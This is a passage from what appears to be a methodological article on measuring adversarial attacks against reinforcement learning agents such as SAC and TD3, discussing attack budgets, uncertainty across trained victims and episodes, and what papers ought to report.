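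| Cap on corrupted steps | SAC, evasion | SAC, inducing | TD3, evasion | TD3, inducing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,463 | 3,397 | 3,443 | 3,452 |
| 0.5% | 3,335 | 3,489 | 2,845 | 3,072 |
| 1% | 2,220 | 2,224 | 159 | 963 |
| 2% | 55 | 2,901 | 23 | 1,501 |

Without an attack, SAC and TD3 both reached returns of about 3,500. A test at a 0.1% budget would suggest that both resist poisoning. At 1%, the two attacks on SAC looked equally strong, but at 2% one destroyed the agent's performance and the other did less damage than at 1%. The inducing attack on TD3 also did less damage at 2% than at 1%. A larger budget can't weaken the best possible attack, so both increases in return from 1% to 2% must come from the attack's design or from chance.

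A curve of damage against budget shows the budget at which the victim loses half its return. For the evasion attack, this is between 1% and 2% for SAC and between 0.5% and 1% for TD3. The tested budgets should range from one that causes almost no damage to one that causes nearly complete failure. Readers can compare curves from different environments if the curves plot normalised impact against scaled budget.

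### Victims, episodes and chance

These papers use "±" for different quantities. Zhang and colleagues use it for the standard deviation over episodes, Korkmaz for the standard error of the mean, and Sasnauskas and colleagues for two standard errors, roughly a 95% confidence interval. With 50 episodes and a standard deviation of 542, the same result would be written as ±542, ±77 or ±153, respectively.

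Normalising can add uncertainty. In James Bond, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the agent's score to 285 points. The standard error of that score was 25, about 5% of the normal score, but the standard error of the normalised impact was 0.23. Most of the extra uncertainty probably comes from the normal score, which the formula includes. When two attacks share a normal score, comparing their raw scores is more precise.

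More episodes with one victim reduce the uncertainty about that victim, but they can't show whether another training run would produce an equally robust one. Let $\sigma_v$ be the standard deviation between victims trained with different random seeds, and $\sigma_e$ the standard deviation between one victim's episodes. With $n$ victims and $m$ episodes each, the standard error of the overall average is

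$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_v^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}}$$

If the standard deviation is $\sigma_v = 500$ across victims and $\sigma_e = 600$ across episodes, 50 episodes with one victim give a standard error of 507, while the same 50 episodes split evenly among ten victims give 179. When the adversary also learns, each victim needs several independently trained adversaries.

An average over victims can still hide large differences between them. For SAC under the evasion attack, the spread over ten runs was 165 at a cap of 0.5%, 1,134 at 1% and 113 at 2%. (Xu and colleagues call these figures variances, but they look like standard deviations.) At 1%, some agents had probably collapsed while others still walked well, so the average of 2,220 may not describe any of them. Plotting every run would show whether the agents split this way.

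### What a paper must report

Shared software and customary limits have made some experiments easier to match, and surveys such as Schott and colleagues' put the different kinds of attack into one classification. A reader who wants to compare results across environments also needs the following from each paper:

- **The task:** the version of the environment, the reward scale, the maximum episode length, the rule for ending an episode early, and the number of frames per decision.
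- **The perturbation:** what the adversary changes, the number of entries, the norm, and the limit both in original units and after any rescaling.
- **The budget over time:** the limits per step, on the number of attacked steps and per episode, along with how much the adversary actually used.
- **The returns:** raw returns with and without the attack, the discount factor, and the floor and upper reference behind any normalised score.
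- **The controls:** the return under random noise of the same size and the return of a random policy.
- **The attacks:** every attack tried, its access to the victim, its settings, and the computation and practice episodes it used.
- **The curve:** results at several budgets, from little damage to near-total failure.
- **The sample:** the number of trained victims, adversaries per victim and episodes per pair, with individual results and the meaning of "±".
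- **The time of measurement, if the victim is learning:** whether the result describes the best policy, the final policy or the whole of training.
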